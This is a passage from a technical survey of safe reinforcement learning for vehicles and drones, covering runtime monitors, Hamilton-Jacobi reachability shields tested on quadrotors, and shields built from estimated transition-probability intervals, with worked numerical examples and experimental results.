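In this model, the follower alone determines the relative acceleration, so the lead car's speed is treated as constant. If the follower brakes at a gap of 20 metres, the equations predict a gap of 17 metres and a closing speed of 2 m/s one second later. If the lead car also brakes gently, at 3 m/s², the gap is 15.5 metres and the closing speed is 5 m/s. The model monitor rejects this step. The step is well within what RSS allows, because the RSS model includes a lead car that brakes.

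After the monitor rejects a step, Fulton and Platzer let the agent choose any action, including unverified ones. They call the method "justified speculative control" because a model that has just proved wrong no longer justifies the restrictions. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues also lifts its restrictions when its model proves wrong, but for the rest of the run. Fulton and Platzer's monitor checks only the latest step, so the restrictions return as soon as a step fits the model again.

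While the restrictions are off, the safety theorem does not apply, and the agent may even accelerate towards a lead car that has just braked unexpectedly. When the restrictions return, the car may already be too close to stop in time. The controller monitor will then permit only braking, which is the best available action.

The monitor can also raise false alarms. Its simplest form requires the observed position to equal the predicted one exactly, which would almost never happen with noisy sensors. A false alarm here removes the restrictions, whereas in most safety systems it leads to unnecessary caution. A practical version therefore has to include some measurement error in the model.

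Fulton and Platzer tested the method with Q-learning in a simulation. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. They counted how often the follower crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the lead car, or followed steadily. In some tests, they also introduced an error that the model rules out. With a probability of 5%, it moved the cars 2 units closer together. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps:

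| Environment | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With 5% errors | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With 5% errors | Without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The absence of crashes in the first row confirms the proof. The low count of five crashes in the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because the agent fell behind from 96% of the starting states, and a shift of 2 units matters little to a car that is far behind. Neither agent learned the task well, and the monitors mostly replaced crashes with excessive braking.

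In a variant of the method, the agent responds to a rejected step by trying to return to behaviour that fits the model. At error rates of 5%, 25% and 50%, the original method crashed from 3, 18 and 41 starting states, and the variant from 2, 16 and 34. The paper gives only one count for each case, so these differences may be due to chance.

Strauss and Mitsch derived a similar monitor from RSS. It checks the follower's actions and whether the lead car's braking stays within the limit. In one simulation, they gave the follower a faulty controller that kept accelerating when it should have braked. The monitor raised an alarm early enough that proper braking would have prevented the crash.

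That works when the follower is at fault, because the formula leaves room for one response, but the alarm may come too late when the lead car is at fault. If the lead car stops instantly at 102.75 metres and the follower brakes at 4 m/s² with no delay, the follower still hits the lead car at about 9 m/s.

### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, keep the restrictions in place after a model fails. They start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At each step, the program does the following:

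1. It removes every candidate that cannot explain the latest observation.
2. It works out which actions are safe according to all the remaining candidates.
3. It lets the learning agent choose among these actions.

If one of the candidate models is accurate, the system never reaches an unsafe state. Everything that happens is consistent with the accurate model, so the program never removes it and permits only actions that are safe according to it. The engineers don't need to know which candidate is accurate, but they do have to make sure that at least one action is always safe according to all the candidates. This becomes harder with each candidate they add.

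Suppose the designers don't know how well the follower's brakes work. In three candidate models, the brakes deliver 50%, 75% or 100% of the deceleration the controller requests. At first, the car keeps the distance required for the weakest brakes. When the controller requests 4 m/s² for the first time and the car slows by 3 m/s in one second, the program removes the 50% and 100% models, and the car can move closer.

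This procedure can't distinguish the three models if the car never brakes, because they all make the same prediction when it holds its speed. The method therefore has an active version, which sometimes picks a safe action for which the models' predictions differ, such as tapping the brakes. If such an action is always available for every wrong model, the probability that only the accurate model remains approaches 1 over time.

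Writing a separate proof for each candidate model would be laborious, so Fulton and Platzer provide operations that change a model and its proof together. For example, one replaces unknown parameters with measured values, another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, and a third changes a stationary obstacle to one that moves in a circle.

In the cruise control test, an unknown factor multiplied the relative acceleration. The factor stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes and earned more reward than justified speculative control, which crashed 204 times. In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection with another car and then avoid a pedestrian, who might stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. The program restored the full set of candidates between the two tasks, because what it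 had learned about the other car didn't help it predict the pedestrian.

The set of candidates in these experiments included the accurate model, as the theorem requires. Without the accurate model, observations may eventually rule out every candidate. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining candidate. When none remain, every action meets this condition, so the agent is unrestricted again, and it stays that way because the basic algorithm never restores a candidate. Designers need a fallback for an empty set, just as they do for the paradise state.

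The method also does little to settle how hard the lead car might brake. If the candidate models have limits of 6, 8 and 10 m/s², the follower has to keep 114 metres, the distance for a limit of 10. If the lead car brakes at 9, the program removes the first two candidates, but the required distance doesn't change. Gentler braking can't rule out the candidate with a limit of 10, because that model allows it too. The follower would therefore have to keep 114 metres even after years behind cars that never braked harder than 5.

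Every use of the brakes shows how well they work, but a limit on rare behaviour is shown to be wrong only when somebody exceeds it. To justify a shorter gap, a designer would need a statistical argument that harder braking is sufficiently unlikely, and the guarantee would be probabilistic. Koopman and colleagues accept such a guarantee for the choice between their domains. Their car would estimate which limits apply from evidence such as the temperature or a weather report, and the estimate could be wrong. Fulton and Platzer's method avoids this risk by guarding against every possibility that it cannot rule out.

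## The quadrotor: a safe set revised in flight

Fulton and Platzer tested their monitors on simulated cars. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017; journal version 2019), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues tried a related idea on real quadrotors, which are small four-rotor helicopters. The quadrotors learned to fly up and down in a room while a shield kept them off the floor and ceiling. During one flight, the researchers switched on a fan that their model did not include.

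An on-board controller kept the quadrotor stable sideways, so the model needs only two states, height and vertical speed. The motor command, a number from 0 to 1, sets the upward acceleration. The researchers measured this relation by putting each quadrotor on a scale and recording how much lighter it became at different commands. The model also adds a disturbance term to the acceleration to represent every force it leaves out. The height must stay between 0 and 2.8 metres.

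### The game in continuous time

In this safety game, the controller and the disturbance both act at every instant rather than in rounds, and the disturbance may take any value within a given bound. It doesn't matter which side moves first, because a given disturbance adds the same acceleration whatever the motors do.

Suppose full thrust accelerates the quadrotor upward at 5 m/s² after subtracting gravity, and the disturbance is at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, 3.5 m/s² is left for braking. A quadrotor that is 1 metre up and falling at 2 m/s needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 metres to stop, so the controller can guarantee a clearance of 0.43 metres.

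This guaranteed clearance is the value of the state, written V. It is the smallest clearance that ever occurs when the controller tries to keep it large and the disturbance always does the most harm. The winning region consists of the states where V is at least 0. Solving a finite safety game only sorts states into winning and losing ones, whereas V also gives the margin in metres.

The method for computing V is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the type of equation that defines it:

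```
0 = min { l(x) − V(x,t),  ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d [ ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) ] }
V(x,T) = l(x)
```

- l(x) is the present clearance in state x, which is the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is closer.
- f(x,u,d) is the rate at which height and speed change under motor command u and disturbance d.
- ∂V/∂x gives the change in V for a small change in height or speed. Multiplied by f, it gives the rate at which V changes as the quadrotor moves.
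- "max over u, min over d" means that the controller picks the command that raises V fastest, assuming the worst disturbance within the bound.
- ∂V/∂t accounts for the time left until the end of the horizon, T. At T itself, only the present clearance counts.
- l(x) − V(x,t) can't be negative, because the smallest clearance on a flight can't exceed the present one.

A program works backwards from T on a grid of heights and speeds, much as the finite game's solution works backwards from the unsafe states. If the horizon is long enough, V stops changing inside the winning region, so ∂V/∂t becomes zero there.

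In the example, the fall alone lowers V by 2 metres per second, and braking at 3.5 m/s² raises it at the same rate. V therefore stays at 0.43 metres while the disturbance is at its worst. With no disturbance, V rises by about 0.86 metres per second under full thrust.

### Letting the learner fly until the edge

The shield lets the learning algorithm choose any motor command while V is above 0. When V reaches 0, it applies the command that raises V fastest. It doesn't need to look a step ahead, because a state that changes continuously cannot leave the winning region without V first reaching 0. A smaller correction would also satisfy the proof, but Fisac and colleagues chose the strongest one because it leaves more margin if the model is wrong.

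Their first flight tested this rule with a fixed disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s². The quadrotor had to alternate between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The researchers set all the learner's parameters to zero and started the quadrotor in mid-air, so it dropped at first. The shield applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor.

For the next few seconds, control switched rapidly between the learner and the shield near the edge. This slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands, and the shield kept replacing those commands. After about 40 seconds, the learner climbed away from the floor. The quadrotor never crashed, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target heights, with the shield intervening only during fast descents.

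### Learning the disturbance bound

A bound of 1.5 m/s² everywhere is a guess that may be too cautious or too optimistic. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the disturbance during flight by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the observed acceleration at each measurement.

A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, uses these measurements to estimate the disturbance at every state, including states the quadrotor has not visited. It assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. For each height and speed, it gives a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows further away. The bound at each state is the interval that contains the disturbance with 95% probability. If the mean is −0.5 m/s² and the standard deviation is 0.4 m/s², the interval runs from about −1.28 to 0.28 m/s².

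The 95% applies to each state separately, so it is not a 95% chance of a safe flight. If the disturbances at 20 states were independent, the chance of all 20 lying within their intervals would be only 36%. Disturbances at neighbouring states are closely related, so the actual chance is higher, but it can still be well below 95%. Fisac and colleagues prove that, at a single state, the shield's command keeps V from falling with a probability of at least 95%. This probability changes as new measurements arrive, and it depends on the Gaussian process describing the disturbance correctly.

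### Checking the bound between updates

Recomputing V took about 2 seconds in these flights and can take minutes in other systems. In the meantime, the shield uses the old bound but checks it against each new measurement. If new measurements move the mean in the example from −0.5 to −1 m/s², the probability that the disturbance lies within the old interval drops from 95% to about 76%. When this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the shield takes over, even if V is still above 0, and hands control back once the probability recovers.

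The takeover moves the quadrotor to states with a higher V, which can restore safety without a new computation. A theorem shows that if the bound is correct everywhere on one contour of V (a curve along which V is constant), the shield can keep the quadrotor inside that contour forever, however wrong the bound is elsewhere. For instance, if a fan matters only where V is below 0.3 metres, the quadrotor can stay inside the 0.5-metre contour, a smaller safe set that was already part of the old solution.

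To use this theorem fully, the shield would have to calculate the probability that such a contour exists and take over when that probability gets too low. This would put a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. But a contour has infinitely many points, and the available numerical methods could efficiently handle only about 25 at a time. The flights therefore used the simpler check, which considers only the present state. It guarantees, with the chosen probability, that V does not fall at that moment, but not that the whole flight is safe.

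The second flight shows why the check is needed even without a fan. The quadrotor again started with a disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds, the program computed a new bound from the data so far, and the resulting safe set took effect at about 12 seconds. This set was too large because the quadrotor had visited too few states. The measured disturbance soon came close to the new bound, so the shield took over several times and kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a third safe set, smaller than the second but larger than the first. The quadrotor then followed its target again, and the shield no longer took over for lack of confidence.

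### The fan

For the third flight, Fisac and colleagues used a smaller quadrotor, which wind affects more easily, and a bound of 2 m/s². The quadrotor followed a slow wave up and down. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew at it from the side and slightly upward. The on-board controller used some of the thrust to hold the quadrotor steady against the wind, which created a vertical force that the model did not include. This force was stronger closer to the floor.

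With the online check, the shield detected the mismatch near the floor, took over and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without the check, the shield was still active but relied on a V computed for weaker disturbances. The quadrotor hit the floor several times, and did so again the next time its target led it into the wind.

The paper shows one trajectory with the check and one without, so it gives no crash rate. With the check, the quadrotor stopped following its target wherever the fan was strong. The check tightens the restrictions after a step that doesn't fit the model, whereas Fulton and Platzer's first monitor lifts them.

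The shield still computes its command from the model it has just flagged as unreliable. Near a floor this matters little, because full thrust is the right response to almost any vertical disturbance. On a machine where the right response depends on the direction of the disturbance, the shield's takeover could make things worse.

### What has to be true

The proofs assume that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, so the same height and speed always produce the same disturbance. A fan that starts after 45 seconds breaks this assumption, so the good result in the third flight is experimental evidence and does not follow from the theorems. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less.

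The disturbance must also vary smoothly from state to state. A quadrotor that has flown only in calm air will predict calm air nearby, so it would have no warning of the sharp edge of a jet of air. The state must also be known, and in these flights a motion-capture system in the room measured it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) extends the method to noisy state estimates by enlarging the unsafe set according to the current uncertainty.

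Finally, the quadrotor needs time to react. Suppose it is 0.8 metres up and falling at 2 m/s when a downward disturbance of 3 m/s² begins. The old bound of 1.5 m/s² gives a V of 0.23 metres, so the learner is still in control. But with only 2 m/s² left for braking, the quadrotor needs 1 metre to stop. Even if it applies full thrust immediately, it hits the floor at about 0.9 m/s. The real fan's effect increased gradually towards the floor, so the check could detect a weak disturbance before the strong one.

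In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) address this problem by assuming that the disturbance will keep growing at the fastest rate measured recently. In their simulation, a drone descended between buildings into stronger wind. A shield based only on the wind at the drone's present position failed in 96% of 50 runs. One that assumed the strongest wind everywhere never failed, but it often kept the drone from leaving its starting area. The new method failed in 2% and came closest to the goals. In tests with a real drone, the drone crashed in four of five flights with a shield that adapted only to the present disturbance, and in none with the new method. However, the researchers added the disturbances in these flights to the drone's position readings instead of using wind.

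### Faster computation

The grid for V grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the graph of a finite game does. With 50 points per variable, the two states of vertical flight need 2,500 grid points, and six states would need over 15 billion. Approximations help with some larger systems. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2021 paper, reports that updating the safe set of a ten-dimensional model took 3.3 minutes on average.

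For small models, the wait for a new solution has almost disappeared. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve two-dimensional problems in 7 to 14 milliseconds on a workstation's graphics processor. A four-dimensional problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable and 220 milliseconds with 51. A shield could therefore recompute V many times a second. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested this in a shield on a robot whose disturbances change during the flight. Faster computation doesn't help if the data used to set the new bound are misleading, as they were in the second quadrotor flight.

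### Recent tests on real machines

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 test that closely resembles the fan experiment. A small quadrotor flew past an obstacle while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. The shield uses a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the clearance may shrink in each step. It compares 250,000 candidate wind forces with the last three measured steps and uses the best fit. With this shield, the quadrotor stayed outside the safety limit around the obstacle in all eight flights. It crossed the limit in six of eight flights when the same shield used a fixed model that assumed no wind.

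Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm permanently removes a candidate after one contradiction. On the quadrotor, a candidate that fits badly now can return when the wind changes, because older measurements no longer count. The safety proof requires the shield to also guard against a candidate at least as pessimistic as reality, and it requires some command to satisfy every condition. The real flights used only the best-fitting candidate, which may be too optimistic.

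The second requirement also matters in practice. In AL-Sunni and colleagues' simulations, the program let the original command through unfiltered whenever it found no permitted one. Every collision with the competing adaptive shields followed a failure to find a permitted command. With a shield designed for the worst-case wind, the quadrotor avoided all collisions in 26 runs, but only because it flew out of the arena, and it never reached the goal.

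Learning the disturbance can also give the agent more freedom. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a small drone through a narrowing canyon, where its own airflow bounced off the walls. Their shield accepted 25% of the learner's actions in the canyon with a fixed worst-case bound on the disturbance, and 63% with a bound learned from recent measurements. Each figure is an average over five flights. They note that the method does not cover abrupt disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone.

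Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a shield on a full-sized car. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor at up to 75 km/h, but the shield kept the car's centre of gravity inside it in every session. The model had eight state variables, too many to compute V on a grid, so the shield used a neural network to approximate V. Because V was approximate, no proof covers the result.

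The network takes the road's grip as an input, and the researchers deliberately entered wrong values. The true grip coefficient was 0.92, and the shield still worked with values from 0.80 to 1.00. In simulation, the car left the corridor in 43% of runs when the assumed grip was 0.20 too high, and in 40% when it was 0.20 too low.

The second figure arises because the model assumes a single, low grip value. This leaves out the behaviour of a car with more grip, so the real car responds to the shield's corrections in ways the model rules out. A wider disturbance bound would not make the shield less safe, but assuming one low grip value does not widen the model.

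## Shields computed from estimated probabilities

The quadrotor's shield used a range of possible forces learned in flight. A probabilistic shield such as the delivery drone's needs probabilities instead, and it fails if they are wrong.

Two studies estimate the probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tries every action many times in a simulator, calculates how far off the estimates could be, and computes a shield that is safe for every probability in that range. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent trains, when an unlucky outcome may be a real crash.

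### From counts to intervals

Suppose a simulated drone flies past a wall 100 times and the wind pushes it into the wall 5 times. The estimated collision probability is 5%, but a true probability of 3% or 8% could easily produce the same count.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every probability that is reasonably compatible with the count. Its lower end is the probability at which 5 or more crashes would occur in only 2.5% of such experiments. Its upper end is the probability at which 5 or fewer would occur in only 2.5% of them. For k crashes in n trials and an allowed error τ, the formula is:

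```
lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2;     k,     n − k + 1)     (0 if k = 0)
upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)         (1 if k = n)
```

Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, a standard function in statistics software. With τ = 5%, at least 95% of such experiments produce an interval that contains the true probability.

| Trials | Crashes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
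| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.37% |

All of a shield's intervals must be right at the same time. If an MDP has 10,000 transitions and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, about 500 of them may be wrong. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the allowed error among the transitions. If the total is 5%, each transition gets 0.0005%, which raises the upper end of the interval in the last row of the table from 0.37% to 1.3%.

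Many earlier programs used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error that depends only on the number of trials. If 1,000 trials produce no crashes, the upper end of its interval for the crash probability is 4.3%, more than ten times the Clopper-Pearson figure. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found that better intervals, combined with an analysis of the MDP's structure, cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

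### The worst case within the intervals

The intervals define a robust MDP, in which the probabilities are known only to lie in given sets and an adversary chooses among them. The outcome is then drawn at random according to the chosen probabilities, whereas in a safety game the opponent chooses the outcome directly.

To compute the shield, a program finds a number β(s) for each state s. It is an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible and the adversary picks the worst probabilities:

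```
β(s) = 1                                              if s is unsafe
β(s) = min over a, max over μ in P(s,a), Σ μ(s')·β(s')   otherwise
```

P(s,a) contains every probability distribution over the next states in which each probability lies in its interval. The program repeatedly applies the calculation on the right, called the robust Bellman operator, until the values converge.

Suppose a move has three possible outcomes:

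| Outcome | Probability interval | β of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on course | 85% to 95% | 0 |
| Drifts towards the wall | 2% to 10% | 0.2 |
| Hits the wall | 1% to 6% | 1 |

The adversary first gives each outcome its lowest probability, which leaves 12 percentage points to distribute. It adds 5 to hitting the wall, raising it to its limit of 6%, and the remaining 7 to drifting, raising it to 9%. Drifting cannot reach its limit of 10% because the three probabilities would then add up to more than 1. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.06 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 7.8%.

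This caution can make the shield block acceptable actions when the true risk is just below the limit. With a 5% chance of a crash per step, the drone's total risk at the two-step wall was just within the 10% limit. After 1,000 trials with 50 crashes, the upper end of the interval is 6.5% per step, or 12.6% for both steps, so the shield keeps the drone away. The shield would let the drone pass only after roughly 100,000 trials with the same crash rate.

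### What the soundness theorem guarantees

To limit the total risk, the shield uses the safety levels that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduced in 2025. As before, the agent chooses a level for every possible next state, and no level may be lower than that state's β. The new rule is that the average of the next levels must not exceed the current level for any probabilities within the intervals. The soundness theorem states that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows these rules keeps the risk within the specified limit. The argument works by induction:

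1. With no moves left, the probability of a violation is 1 in an unsafe state, whose level is 1, and 0 elsewhere. It is therefore at most the current level.
2. Suppose this also holds for the next n moves. The probability of a violation within n + 1 moves is then at most the average of the levels the agent chose for the next states.
3. Because the true probabilities lie within the intervals, this average is at most the worst-case average, which the rule keeps at or below the current level.
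4. The claim therefore holds for any number of moves. The level at the start is the limit in the specification, so the total risk stays within that limit.

The shield may also cap the probability that the agent takes a risky action. In the earlier four-move example, action B had a 10% chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the total limit was 10%. If an engineer tries B 1,000 times and it fails 100 times, the interval for its failure probability is 8.2% to 12.0%. The shield cannot allow B outright because the risk could be as high as 12%, but the agent may choose it with a probability of up to 83%, since 0.83 × 12% is about 10%. At 83%, the true risk is 8.3%.

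The 10% limit applies to each flight, while the 95% confidence applies to the data used to compute the shield. If a company installs the same shield in 1,000 drones, the data are either good enough for all of them or possibly misleading for all.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that with exact values of β, the shield allows the best policy that is safe in the robust MDP. Under some further conditions, this policy approaches the best safe policy in the real MDP as the data grow and the intervals shrink. With little data, its reward may be much lower.

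### Point estimates against intervals

A simpler method treats the estimated probabilities as exact. If the engineer tries B only 20 times, there is a 12% chance that it never fails. The estimated failure probability is then zero, so the shield permits B at all four moves, with a total risk of 34%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data runs from 0% to 16.8%, so a robust shield would let the agent choose B at the first move with probability at most 59%.

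Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two methods in six simulated tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at or below 20 | 50% |
| 15×15 grid world | Never enter a cell with a bomb | 50% |
| 15×15 grid world, variant | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 99% |
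| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 95% |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 50% |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate numbers of samples, the shields based on point estimates often failed to meet the required probability, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the program could construct them, but with few samples their agents earned less. In slippery Pac-Man, with the smallest samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield existed. With more data, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

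The failures of the point-estimate shields are clear evidence against them. The robust shields' record is weaker evidence in their favor, so the case for them rests mainly on the theorem. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 are safe, the true violation rate could be as high as 18%, so the test cannot confirm that a shield meets a 95% or 99% safety requirement.

The theorem does not cover safety during data collection. The samples came from a simulator that could start in any state and try any action, including fatal ones. If the real wind differs from the simulator's, the intervals still describe the simulator's wind, however narrow they are.

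### Transitions nobody has seen

After 1,000 trials without a crash, the interval for the crash probability still extends up to 0.37%. More trials lower this upper limit, but it never reaches zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the interval therefore cannot prove that a transition is impossible.

A risk of up to 0.37% per step adds up to about 7% over 20 steps, which a designer might accept. But the shield is computed without a time horizon, so if the adversary may assume an unseen crash in every state, β equals 1 everywhere and no shield exists.

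Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the problem with a coin that is tossed repeatedly. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if each toss has any fixed chance of heads, however small, and 0 if it has none. No finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases.

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves a related impossibility result about checking whether a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. In its example, the system waits in one state and moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. Until someone observes this move, the system looks identical to one that is stuck forever. If the system starts by entering the waiting state, observing the move with probability at least 1 − δ takes about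 log δ / log(1 − ε) samples. This number has no upper limit if ε can be arbitrarily small.

One way out is to assume a minimum probability, p_min, for every transition that can occur at all. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) already used this assumption for systems without choices, and *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) used it for MDPs. With a p_min of 0.001, the chance of missing a particular transition in N samples is at most 0.999 to the power of N:

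| Samples of the action | Chance of missing the transition |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,995 | 5% |
| 4,603 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

At 95% confidence, 2,995 samples are enough to detect one transition. The 15×15 grid world has 225 cells and 5 actions, or 1,125 combinations. If each combination could have one such transition, a 95% chance of missing none would require about 10,000 samples per combination, or 11 million in total.

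Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a stricter test, adding up the lower ends of the intervals for all observed outcomes. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. With a p_min of 0.001 and 95% intervals, an action that always leads to the same state passes after about 3,700 samples. An action with two outcomes, at 90% and 10%, needs about 1.4 million samples because both lower ends have to be very close to the true values.

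All these figures depend on p_min being right. If a dangerous transition has a probability of 0.0001 instead of at least 0.001, there is a 74% chance that 2,995 samples will not include it, and the shield will then treat it as impossible. A drone that makes 1,000 such moves has a 10% chance of crashing as a result. An engineer may be able to read p_min from a program's code, but nothing guarantees such a lower bound for wind or other drivers.

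The alternative is to assume that the engineers know the transition graph, which lists every possible transition but not its probability. They then need the samples only to judge which of the listed risks are small enough to accept. As with the water tank's model, the guarantee fails if the graph omits a transition.

### Re-estimating the shield during training

Collecting data from crashes is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road, so several researchers have combined data collection with shielding. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns an MDP from the agent's experience, computes a shield from it, and repeats both steps with new data. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes earlier shields that simulate the policy's next steps in a learned model and intervene if the predicted risk is too high. In *Adaptive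 Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, 2025), experts write the shield together with a proof that allows it to adapt as knowledge accumulates. The approximate guarantee of *ProSh* depends on the error of a learned cost estimate.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the transition graph is known and start with no data about the probabilities. Their program repeats three steps:

1. It estimates an interval for the probability of every transition in the graph.
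2. It computes a shield that permits an action if the worst-case risk of a violation within the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets this limit, it permits those whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest.
3. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes with this shield, and the program records the outcome of every action.

This shield does not track the risks the agent has already taken, so, like the drone's shield, it does not limit the total risk to 5%.

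The default intervals also have no guarantee. The program starts with a wide interval and averages it with the data, giving the starting interval the weight of 5 to 10 samples. If the starting interval is 0% to 100% and the agent sees 50 crashes in 1,000 trials, the updated interval is about 5.0% to 5.9%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data is about three times as wide. If the true probability is 5%, the program's interval after 1,000 trials contains it less than half the time.

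The researchers also tested intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which do have a guarantee, but only for a single estimate. Kueffner and colleagues show that many earlier methods wrongly use the whole error allowance again at each new estimate. A program that collects data until the result looks precise enough can then stop when the interval is wrong. With nine updates and a 10% allowance for each, the simplest upper bound on the chance of at least one error is 90%. Dividing the allowance among the updates solves this but makes the intervals wider. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that, with the chosen confidence, are all correct however long the program runs. Their program needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

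### How a cautious shield prevents learning

An adaptive shield can permanently block a harmless move. Suppose an agent has tried such a move 10 times without an accident. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its risk then extends up to 31%, so a shield with a 5% limit blocks the move. Lowering the upper end below 5% would take 72 accident-free trials in total, but the agent cannot try the move while it is blocked, so further training does not change the estimate.

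The shield blocks the move because there is too little data about it, just as it would block a move with a known risk of 31%. Brorholt and colleagues found that blocking moves for lack of data can keep the agent out of large parts of the environment, even where every action is safe.

An optimistic shield would use the lower end of the interval instead. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. Permitting the action lets the agent collect the missing data, but the true risk may be above the limit.

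The main proposed solution is to let the agent ignore the shield occasionally. On 5% of steps, it picks a random action from the full list, including blocked ones. With four actions, it would try a particular blocked action on 1.25% of its visits to that state, so the missing 62 trials would take about 5,000 visits.

Letting an agent take random actions that the shield has not permitted gives up the safety guarantee during training, because a random action may drive a car over the edge. When agents could choose randomly only among permitted actions, they eventually stopped discovering new actions once the shield accepted one route. In two of the five test environments, this kept them from finding better routes. In some of the others, the first route was already good enough.

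### Five environments

Brorholt and colleagues compared their method with an unshielded agent, which received penalties for violations, and with an agent whose "oracle" shield used the true probabilities. They repeated each configuration 100 times. The table shows how the final policies performed with the adaptive shield:

| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a vertical distance from another plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
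| Antlion | Walk around a predator to reach a goal | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, riskier one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The shield made the largest difference in the last two environments. At the crossroads, the unshielded agent took the riskier road, earned a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. In the gravity environment, it earned 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes, because the checkpoint rewards outweighed the penalty for crashing. The agent with the oracle shield earned 19.86 there and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. The agent with the adaptive shield was about as safe but earned less than half as much.

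During training, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many violations in most environments as agents with the oracle shield. Unshielded agents generally had more. In three environments, rewards fell temporarily after the first shield update because the new shield permitted different actions and the agent had to adapt.

### Why the robust shield was not always the safest

In the aircraft environment, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the robust shield, compared with 5.2% with a less cautious estimator. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven data. The agent finds an imperfect route early and visits it often, which narrows the intervals along it. A better route that the agent has rarely tried keeps wide intervals, so it looks more dangerous.

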